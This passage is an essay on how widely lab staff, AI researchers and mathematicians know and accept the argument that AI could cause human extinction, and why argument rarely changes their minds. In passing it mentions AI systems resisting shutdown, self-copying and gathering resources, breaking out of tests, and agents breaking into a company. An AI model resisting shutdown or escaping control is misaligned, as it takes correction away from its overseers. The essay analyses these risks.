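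People could sign without believing in the extinction risk, so the figures do not give even a minimum for how many accept it. Signatories gave widely differing reasons in their comments on the website. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to survive. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, stressed that AI agents can now find and exploit real software flaws, which is a danger even if AI never has goals of its own. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found more reluctant signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

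Soares, MIRI's president, complained that the public could take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of a test, while signatories could privately mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the organisers were right to make it so, because fewer people would have signed a more explicit statement. Because of this ambiguity, the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories believe AI could end humanity.

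Other people may have accepted the risk but refused to sign, perhaps because they distrust the US government, think an agreement with China is impossible, or worry about their careers. On the first day 267 signatories, or 24 per cent, asked to remain anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported the statement. Staff at Google and Meta had less reassurance, since Meta declined to comment when Gold asked about the letter and Google did not immediately respond. Some of the difference between companies may therefore reflect how safe people felt about signing.

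An earlier letter, with far fewer signatures, was much more explicit. The Hill reported that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked for a right to warn the public about risks from advanced AI. They listed human extinction among the possible outcomes of losing control of AI systems, and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from discussing such risks with anyone but their employers. They wanted companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism and to support a culture in which staff could speak openly.

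The first group was challenging its employers, while many of the second were signing something their employers had endorsed, so the difference in numbers does not show that concern grew a hundredfold in two years. Public silence from lab staff was never good evidence that they had not heard the arguments, because, as the earlier letter shows, some of them believed their contracts did not allow them to talk.

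### Resignations and accounts from inside

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A year later Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent systems, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to shiny products. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI around the same time because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at frontier labs between 2023 and September 2026, including the July letter.

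The most direct comparison of how well staff at different labs understand the risk comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he posted. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well but feel they must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. He added that executives and senior researchers at the labs choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

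Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was well placed to observe people who make models more capable. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time" to describe the next year or two. If so, people there also discuss the risk outside the safety teams.

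Coxon is also a Cambridge-trained mathematician in his twenties, very close to the recruit Muehlhauser hoped to find. He spent those three years making models more capable. For at least part of that time he worked among people who, by his account, understood the danger, so a lack of information can't explain why such people keep building them.

There are reasons to be cautious about his account. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he may have known one team well but hardly anyone among the other five thousand people. He had also just resigned in protest, which may have made him more likely to remember conversations that supported his decision. But he left before any of his shares vested, so he gave up money to say this. He also told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety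 to beat its competitors, which he would hardly have volunteered if he only wanted to damage the company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed his colleague Coxon with an estimate above 10 per cent. (Scripps News misreported it as under 10 per cent.) He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both men said that the danger comes from future systems that improve themselves, not from current models. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees had confirmed parts of Coxon's account. But Hubinger works on alignment, so the "we" in his statement that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" may describe his own circle better than it describes employees in other roles, such as sales.

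The list of signatories includes people who work on pretraining, reinforcement learning, robotics and security, as well as the head of Anthropic's coding product, a recruiter, a content producer and several people in sales. So concern about the pace of AI is not confined to safety researchers. We can't tell from the list how common this concern is in each team, because hundreds of entries give only an employer, and many others give only the title "member of technical staff", which could belong to almost anyone who writes code. Several well-known safety researchers also signed, including Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic.

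By late 2026 nearly everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic must have heard that AI might cause human extinction. Their chief executives had said so for years, and a colleague's resignation had made headlines around the world. It is much harder to judge how many could explain instrumental convergence. Someone who works on billing software, for example, may never need to learn the arguments for extinction risk. Anthropic's recent growth makes it more likely that some employees don't know them, because a company that hires thousands of people in under two years can't hire only people who have already read Bostrom.

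### Differences between companies

The letter's signatures fit Coxon's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic, since a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed, whichever headcount is used. One possible reason is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and have probably attracted people who share that concern. Another is that Amodei signed the letter while Altman apparently did not. Fortune also observes that critics who left the industry had mostly targeted OpenAI, which may have driven away some of its most worried employees, including Leike, who now works at Anthropic. If worried people tend to move from OpenAI to Anthropic, the gap could grow even if their total number stayed the same.

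Still, people at OpenAI have heard the argument. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and in September he warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. Coxon complained that many people there had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, which suggests that they had heard of them.

Mowshowitz found xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing from the letter. Its founder, Musk, has warned about extinction for longer than most of the signatories, so a company's absence need not reflect what its leader knows. Staff may have feared his reaction, or nobody may have asked them to sign.

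At Meta, the signatories included the chief scientist of its AI division and its director of alignment and risk. LeCun, who was the company's best-known AI scientist for most of its history and left at the end of 2025, thinks the argument for existential risk is mistaken. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In their view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals that compete for status, and nobody has to build it into a machine.

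Russell replied to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange that even a robot that cares only about fetching coffee would have reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, even if it had no desire for power. LeCun answered that this would matter only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them such objectives without safeguards.

Like those from Gates's interviewees, this objection barely addresses goals that a system picks up by accident in training. LeCun has a partial reply to that too. He thinks language models are hard to control but will never reach human-level intelligence, and he wants to replace them with systems that plan towards explicit objectives and have built-in guardrails. Whether such systems would work, and whether anyone will build them before language models become dangerous, are open engineering questions.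 LeCun has heard the argument from Russell himself and replied in detail, so explaining it again is unlikely to change his mind.

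## What happens when people hear the arguments

If most sceptics, like LeCun, already know the argument and reject it, explaining it would recruit very few of them. Field suggests that scepticism among AI experts may instead come more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, spreading the arguments could help, but Field infers this from a correlation between familiarity and concern, which could have other causes.

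### Why people who know more worry more

Two of Field's comparisons appear stronger than the weak overall correlation. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

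But probably only about 20 people knew scalable oversight, so the 15 per cent who agreed were three people. The seven or so safety researchers gave the off-switch statement an average of 1.29 out of 5, so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23 per cent. With numbers that small, the gap between 23 and 41 per cent could easily be chance. Gates found a similar pattern in the 2022 interviews, where researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. So the correlation is probably real but modest.

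The link between knowing the arguments and worrying about AI could have three explanations. The arguments may persuade people. People who already worry about AI may read more about it and learn the vocabulary that way. Or some other trait, such as a taste for abstract reasoning or a belief that very capable AI is coming soon, may make people both read the arguments and worry. All three may apply to the same person. Turner's reading seems to have persuaded him, but his concern probably also led him to read more, and he was already unusual in enjoying hundreds of blog posts about reasoning.

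An experiment could separate these explanations. Organisers could randomly assign researchers who volunteer for a serious course on the arguments to take it now or in a year, then ask both groups about the risk after six months. If the arguments persuade people, those who took the course should be more worried than those still waiting. If worry only leads people to read, or a third trait causes both the worry and the reading, the two groups should give similar answers. To tell those last two explanations apart, the organisers could follow the waiting group and check whether the most worried people read more over the following months than less worried people with similar tastes and expectations about AI.

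Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to detect a 10-point difference in the share who accept an argument. Field's reading test was much too small and too brief to settle the question.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for about 35. One of Kestin's objections was that language models may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

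Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, or from 50 to 70 per cent using the midpoints. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median can only move by whole ranges. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

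| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if the arguments persuade people most when they first hear them and have less effect each time after that. Random error can't plausibly explain it, since careless answers would go down about as often as up.

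There was no control group of people who answered twice without hearing the talk, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the setting. People answered the speaker's survey the second time just after spending an hour with him, and he thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Anonymity would have reduced the pressure to give the answer he wanted, but not removed it. People also reported their prior exposure only after the event. Those who found the talk eye-opening may have decided that they had known only a little before, which alone would produce some of the pattern in the table. Nobody followed up later to check whether people kept their new estimates.

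The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same wording. Only one of the 89 audience respondents said they had heard nothing about the arguments before that day, so the audience survey gives almost no information about people who have never heard the case, who are the people the claim is about.

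Before the talk, people who had read a lot about the risk did not give higher estimates than people who had read little. This seems to contradict Field's result, but it may be due to who attended. Someone who has read almost nothing about AI risk but spends an evening at a talk about a book with that title is probably worried already. The people who know little and worry little, who would create the correlation elsewhere, did not attend.

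### Months of argument between forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested persuasion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them online, at first with others in their own group, and could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on this.

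The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the experts and superforecasters should have converged. He suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little for even a clever person to absorb them. Some participants' recollections support him. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by then. Another doubted that written comments were a good way to discuss anything so complicated.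 Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

The tournament also gives some evidence for a third trait. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks too. Knowing about instrumental convergence can't make nuclear war look more dangerous, so there must be a more general cause. It could be temperament, as one commenter on the results suggested. He or she thought that openness to strange ideas and a general sense that the world is dangerous explain much of the disagreement, and proposed giving everyone a personality test. The cause could also be social, since effective altruists discuss all of these risks, and about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

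In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more effort. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1 per cent and explained their reasons well. The other 11 participants were safety researchers and other well-informed people whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views and look for evidence that would change their minds.

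| | Median hours spent | Median estimate at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

After 80 hours of argument, the sceptics had barely changed their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their median rose and their mean fell. Five people raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. If each further 80 hours had the same effect on the median sceptic's odds, it would take about 29 more rounds to reach 20 per cent.

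The concerned group moved more, and in it six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six credited how governments and the public responded to the newly released GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics said. So people on both sides argued at length with capable opponents, who persuaded hardly any of them.

This happens in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their academic opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories.

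The result probably understates how many ordinary sceptics the arguments could persuade, because the institute chose people who had already encountered the arguments in a tournament and remained sceptical. A sample of eleven is also too small to show how common such sceptics are. But the study does show that thoughtful people can spend two working weeks on the case for AI risk and barely change their views.

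### Rejecting an argument one understands

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the sceptics understood the arguments after spending 80 hours on them by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' account of the case for concern included instrumental convergence, the technical difficulty of alignment and the incentives for companies to be careless, much as the concerned group's did. One sceptic even reproduced the tone, complaining on the other side's behalf about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". The sceptics clearly knew much more than a caricature of the case for concern, though the researchers judged the match themselves and allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer.

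The skeptics' most common reason for doubting that AI will cause extinction was that it would take many steps. Someone has to build superintelligent AI, it has to have the wrong goals, people have to fail to stop it, and it has to kill everyone, all before 2100. Carlsmith also multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, but the skeptics used lower numbers. The concerned group replied that survival also requires many things to go right. Both descriptions can be accurate, so listing the steps doesn't settle the disagreement unless people also agree on how likely each step is and whether one step makes the next more likely.

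The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because people live in remote places and are good at surviving, so an AI would have to be determined to finish them off. This is a strong reason for a low estimate on the institute's question, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of control in which people survive. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to expect takeover without extinction. But the difficulty of killing everyone can't explain most of the disagreement, because when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the median sceptic said 1 per cent and the median concerned participant said 32.

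Several sceptics objected to the kind of argument as much as to its content. They didn't want to base a forecast on thought experiments, because similar reasoning about the future has often been wrong, but they said they would take real demonstrations seriously. One of the most useful questions the two sides found was whether, by 2030, evaluators would show that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected even its answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again now that AI agents have broken into a real company.

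Another reason sceptics gave was that people will probably solve the problem, or enough of it. They expected developers to test and restrict dangerous systems, and one thought the other side underrated safeguards that are very good but not perfect. MIRI would answer that if a safeguard fails even once against a system more capable than its makers, there will be no chance to fix it. That depends on whether the first serious failure would be fatal, which people can't know for certain from reading.

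Some sceptics thought that 2100 was too soon. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by then, slightly more than the concerned group did, but they expected its effects to take far longer to arrive. The median sceptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045. The two groups were much closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent.

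Events since then have weakened the case for expecting slow progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. But the participants with the most accurate short-term forecasts did not lean towards any particular view on existential risk, so the results don't show which side is right about extinction. A forecaster could also misjudge how soon AI would reach that level in mathematics and still be right about how hard it is to kill everyone.

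The two groups' reasons seemed to come from different pictures of the world. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both starting points are reasonable, and each group had heard about the other's.

The word "sceptic" can also be misleading. Many in the group thought their own low estimates were worryingly high, and one said that a 1 per cent risk was a high risk. Someone who believes that could sensibly decide to do safety research, so recruiters don't need to persuade them that the risk is 20 per cent. A study that measures only changes in people's probability estimates may miss those who already have enough reason to help.

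### What researchers find persuasive

People could hear the arguments and remain unpersuaded because the version they got didn't suit them. Gates studied which introductory readings machine learning researchers prefer. According to Field's summary, they like texts written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers, and prefer technical writing to philosophy. This would be a reason not to give them Bostrom, whose argument is about what any intelligent agent would do and hardly depends on how the agent is built.

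Field connects this to a distinction drawn by Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI's idea of talent in 2013. Steinhardt says engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that current technology makes implausible. If he is right, an engineer may reject Russell's story about the cancer cure because it is not the kind of evidence that persuades them, but take an experiment on a deceptive model much more seriously. The sceptical forecasters, most of whom were not engineers, also asked for experimental evidence.

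In Field's reading test, people liked Russell's extract best, but it did not clearly change their views. A bad text may do harm. Some respondents complained that their passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and one noted that the same method would predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. That is a fair objection to one argument about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but someone who reads only that argument may conclude that the rest of the case is equally careless and be harder to interest the next time.

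### How much scepticism exposure could remove

In Field's survey, 37 per cent of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 29 per cent of those who knew the concept of instrumental convergence. If everyone learned the concept and then agreed at the lower rate, agreement with this sceptical view would fall by roughly a fifth. The same calculation for the off-switch statement, excluding safety researchers, gives a fall of about two-fifths.

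Both figures are almost certainly too high, because they are based on the assumption that familiarity causes the entire difference, and some of the people who know these terms learned them after they became worried. The true effect among AI researchers is probably less than a fifth for beliefs like these. It could be larger, since the samples are so small, but it would be surprising if explaining the arguments removed most of the scepticism in the profession.

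People who have never thought about the subject may be easier to persuade. Someone with no opinion about AI and extinction has less to give up than a superforecaster who has spent months defending an estimate of 0.1 per cent in writing. At Harvard, newcomers changed their views the most, and half of Gates's interviewees, most of whom had not heard of alignment, later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Neither study had a control group.

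Exposure can also make people less worried. Only two self-described experts at Harvard changed their answers, and both lowered them. A tournament participant who spent a lot of time on LessWrong admitted that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI progress as hype, and had not been ready to argue with them. Believers, like sceptics, have sometimes heard only a caricature of the other side's case, so a fair exchange would change some of their minds too.

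The effect may also depend on who else has been persuaded. For both groups of forecasters, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would assume that peers they trust had learned something important. A researcher who stays sceptical after reading the argument in a department where nobody takes it seriously might therefore reconsider if three respected colleagues changed their minds. Experiments that persuade people one at a time would not measure this influence, and a calculation that treats each person's chance of accepting the argument as fixed would leave it out.

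## Mathematicians, other scientists and students

When people on LessWrong talk about able people outside safety research, they usually mean mathematicians, above all Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at the University of California, Los Angeles. For years, forum members discussed whether someone should just ask him to work on alignment.

### Writing to Terence Tao

In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. posted a draft email to the mathematician Terence Tao and gave readers until the 23rd to argue against sending it. In the draft, P. told Tao that two leaders of AI research organisations wanted his help. Hassabis of DeepMind had said on a podcast that he would want a team that included Tao as very capable AI approached. Yudkowsky had written that MIRI would pay Tao if he turned up and asked to work on the problem.

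P. was "pretty sure" that most people of Tao's ability had either not heard of alignment or had dismissed it, and thought the hard part might be getting them to consider it seriously. P. gave no evidence for this, and the guess does not separate people who have not heard the argument from people who reject it. Hassabis had already mentioned the team to Tao, though not "the full plan", and P. told another reader that Tao knew unaligned AI was a problem.

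Yudkowsky had also explained why MIRI had not made an offer. His advisers always told him that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them, and he added that paying ordinary professors hadn't worked particularly well for MIRI. The advisers may be right, but Yudkowsky didn't mention any attempt to pay someone of Tao's standing, and as far as P. knew, nobody had tried.

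Several readers liked the idea but disliked the email. One thought it read like an order from important people whom Tao had no reason to obey. It contained no argument he could check, only a claim that the problem was urgent and a referral to introductory reading. A reader with a background in mathematics pointed out that Tao's blog already attracts cranks who tell him he is working on the wrong problems, and that he sensibly ignores them. Another said Tao would need a problem stated mathematically, and suggested one about random matrices, on which Tao has written a book.

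Others worried about who would write next, because each clumsy approach uses up some of the recipient's patience and people who act separately can easily make too many. Suppose that 20 forum members each consider writing to Tao, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that they should. The chance that at least one of them writes is 88 per cent. P. had posted the draft partly to prevent this, and asked readers not to send their own emails without telling the others.

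P. accepted that Tao would probably say no, but thought that asking a hundred people like him might give a decent chance of finding someone. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one yes is 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it is under 10 per cent. Their answers would probably not be independent, since the same email would put many of them off for the same reason. One reader would have skipped the famous names and looked for young people who had done impressive technical work but were "dramatically less busy and famous".

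P. then heard that someone with a much better chance would soon contact Tao, and turned to Hassabis and the mathematician Maxim Kontsevich. On a panel with Tao in 2014, Kontsevich had said that AI might match humans at mathematics within their lifetimes, and that working on it might be immoral. A reader later asked what had come of these efforts, but nobody reported a result, so the episode is not evidence of how such people respond when approached.

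### Offering millions

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Greg Colbourn (2023) suggested paying people about $5 million each for a year's work on alignment. A panel of alignment researchers would choose people like Tao or the champion programmer Gennady Korotkevich. Those who accepted would start with a two-week retreat, spending one week reading and one talking to people in the field. Only those who became interested would be offered the year's work. Colbourn thought prestige would matter as well as money, so he wanted a well-known institution to run the program.

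He replied to the objection that mathematicians don't care much about money by saying that few of them have ever turned down an enormous sum for doing something legal and harmless. Someone with no taste for luxury might still want to endow scholarships or found an institute. He also pointed out that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had recruited four Fields medallists, and that Abhinav Kumar, who helped to find the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, had left academia for a hedge fund. The four medallists stayed close to their earlier research, so they are weak evidence that money can persuade mathematicians to change subject. Kumar's move is better evidence, though he may have found finance interesting.

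Colbourn took seriously the risk that recruiting people could make things worse. Some recruits might start wanting to get rich, decide that the danger was overstated, and work on making AI more capable. Others might produce clever papers that everyone felt obliged to read but that had nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had already dismissed the idea of paying eminent outsiders, but Colbourn answered that someone should at least try it. A two-week retreat would have been a cheap way to find out whether such people could become interested. The funders would have learned much less from a year of research, because they would still have needed somebody to judge it.

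No funder tried even the retreat. Colbourn spent about a year asking people privately, and thought a general aversion to risk was probably one reason they declined. He was about to publish the proposal in November 2022 when FTX collapsed, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major funder of AI safety. By the time it appeared, Colbourn thought a worldwide halt to AI development was more urgent.

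One reader thought money was irrelevant and that AI safety was more a social scene, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, than a research community. In their view, many scientists could do good technical work but would not fit in with effective altruists and rationalists, and the field could attract more of them by writing up its ideas as ordinary academic papers.

### A theorist at OpenAI

Asking worked with Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin. Several readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and said that it wasn't mostly about money, though one of P.'s readers understood him to have named a price of $500,000 for the year, so money may have mattered. He said he would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody could answer and on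 which he had an unusual angle, because he had a terrible record of working on topics only because he felt he should.

Jan Leike, who was then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and made Aaronson an offer. P.'s readers were still discussing whether somebody should write to Aaronson when he announced in June 2022 that he would spend a year at OpenAI.

Aaronson had known rationalists and their arguments about AI for years, and he took up safety research once a company with models to study made him a concrete offer. His case supports asking people directly, but it provides little evidence about whether explaining the arguments to people who haven't heard them would bring them into the field.

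Aaronson worked on watermarking during his year there, according to Daniel Filan (2023), who interviewed him. A language model gives each possible next word a probability p, and the software normally picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme instead computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible word from a secret key and the last few words, then picks the word with the largest r^(1/p). Each word still comes up with probability p, so readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether a text contains unusually many words with a high r.

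This is elegant, and it's the sort of small, answerable question he had asked for. It could help people catch cheating and propaganda, but it would not do much about a system with the wrong goals. So even a successful recruit may end up working on a problem that isn't closely related to the one that worried the recruiters.

In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson took it as settled that AI would transform civilisation, but didn't think it followed that future systems would turn the Earth into paperclips. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he described friends in the Bay Area repeatedly asking why he wasn't more frightened and how he could defend OpenAI's existence. A recruiter who had insisted on convincing him of the danger first might have failed to recruit him.

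### What changed mathematicians' minds

Tao's public position has shifted considerably since P.'s draft. In late 2024 he was sceptical of OpenAI's newest model but optimistic about people and machines working together, according to *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026) by the AI critic Gary Marcus. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Tao told the news agency AFP he was overwhelmed by "an existential crisis in my field".

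That crisis was about mathematics, and so was the declaration that 25 Fields medallists issued three days later. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, said he was proud to have signed it. The medallists called the aims of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", because the companies race to solve famous problems while mathematicians use problems mainly to gain understanding. Readers could easily mistake the words "existential" and "misaligned" for a warning about extinction.

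On 16 September, the mathematician Ben Green (2026) announced on Tao's blog, in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, that 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had written to its president to warn of this risk. Tao added that he supported the letter but was ineligible to sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry. The list of signatories later grew to almost 200 researchers.

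Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* quotes the signatories' reasoning. They said that AI systems now work at the level of the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, and thought it highly likely that the systems are comparably strong in cybersecurity, weapons control and biology. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded them that warnings of extinction "must not be dismissed as 'hype'". This suggests that at least some of them had heard such warnings before and been unsure whether to believe them.

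The signatories had personal evidence for the first step of the argument, that companies are building systems more capable than people. AI's mathematical ability is much weaker evidence about whether such a system would have goals its designers didn't intend, and the dangers the signatories list are mostly ones that people could cause by misusing AI. We can't tell from the letter how common their view is among mathematicians, because we don't know how many declined to sign, and the eligibility rule excluded some who know the AI companies best.

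Tao has heard that AI might cause extinction and takes it seriously enough to endorse a warning. He has not announced a move into safety research. In October he said he was on a "war footing" and was doing very little mathematics, but the fight Elisabeth Bumiller describes in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* is over the future of mathematics. He wants to change how universities train mathematicians, and worries that young mathematicians may lose years of work.

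Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026. When reporters asked the four new medallists what they would do next, he said he was about to start at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he planned to work on safety there. It also quotes a machine learning professor who compared this to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager.

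Tsimerman already knew the subject. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports that he had waited for years to see whether AI would become as useful as some researchers claimed. That changed in 2022, when he tried ChatGPT. According to Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026), he thought that if it could write poems, it might learn to write equations. He later stopped supervising graduate students whose work had nothing to do with AI, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI could lead to the death of most or all of humanity. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) attributes his move to OpenAI to the importance of the problem, not to money.

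Tsimerman is one of the 68 people who have won the medal, or about 1.5 per cent of them, which is slightly higher than the more hopeful figure in the calculation about P.'s hundred geniuses. But he took the job almost four years after his evening with ChatGPT. By then AI was solving problems that he might have worked on himself, which is evidence that an email in 2022 could not have included.

Nobody can say yet whether he will be good at safety research. He complains that current practice amounts to asking a model to behave, checking that it does, and stopping if it behaves for long enough. He would prefer controlled tests in which a model can't perform certain operations until some condition holds, but admits that this is much easier to say than to do.

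### Prizes, workshops and institutes

In the 2010s MIRI tried to bring in outsiders by inviting mathematicians and programmers to workshops on its open problems. Soares, then a software engineer at Google, attended one and was running the institute within a couple of years, though he was not a typical participant. He had already found the argument by reading LessWrong, and the workshop gave him a way into the research.

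It's hard to tell whether prizes attract new people to alignment research. In early 2022 Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when its supervisors would prefer a different answer. The center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but the problem remained unsolved, and the number of proposals doesn't show how many entrants were new to alignment. One of P.'s readers described a bigger scheme, with $100 million for whoever solved alignment and $1 million each for a hundred leading researchers to spend a year trying. Even if they all failed, they might tell their friends that the problem was real.

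A prize also needs a question precise enough for judges to recognise an answer. Mathematics has such questions, but safety researchers mostly can't yet offer them to mathematicians. The organisers of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week programme in late 2025, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but have no clear way to do so. That is nearly the opposite of P.'s guess, but the organisers have an interest in believing it and probably meet the keenest mathematicians.

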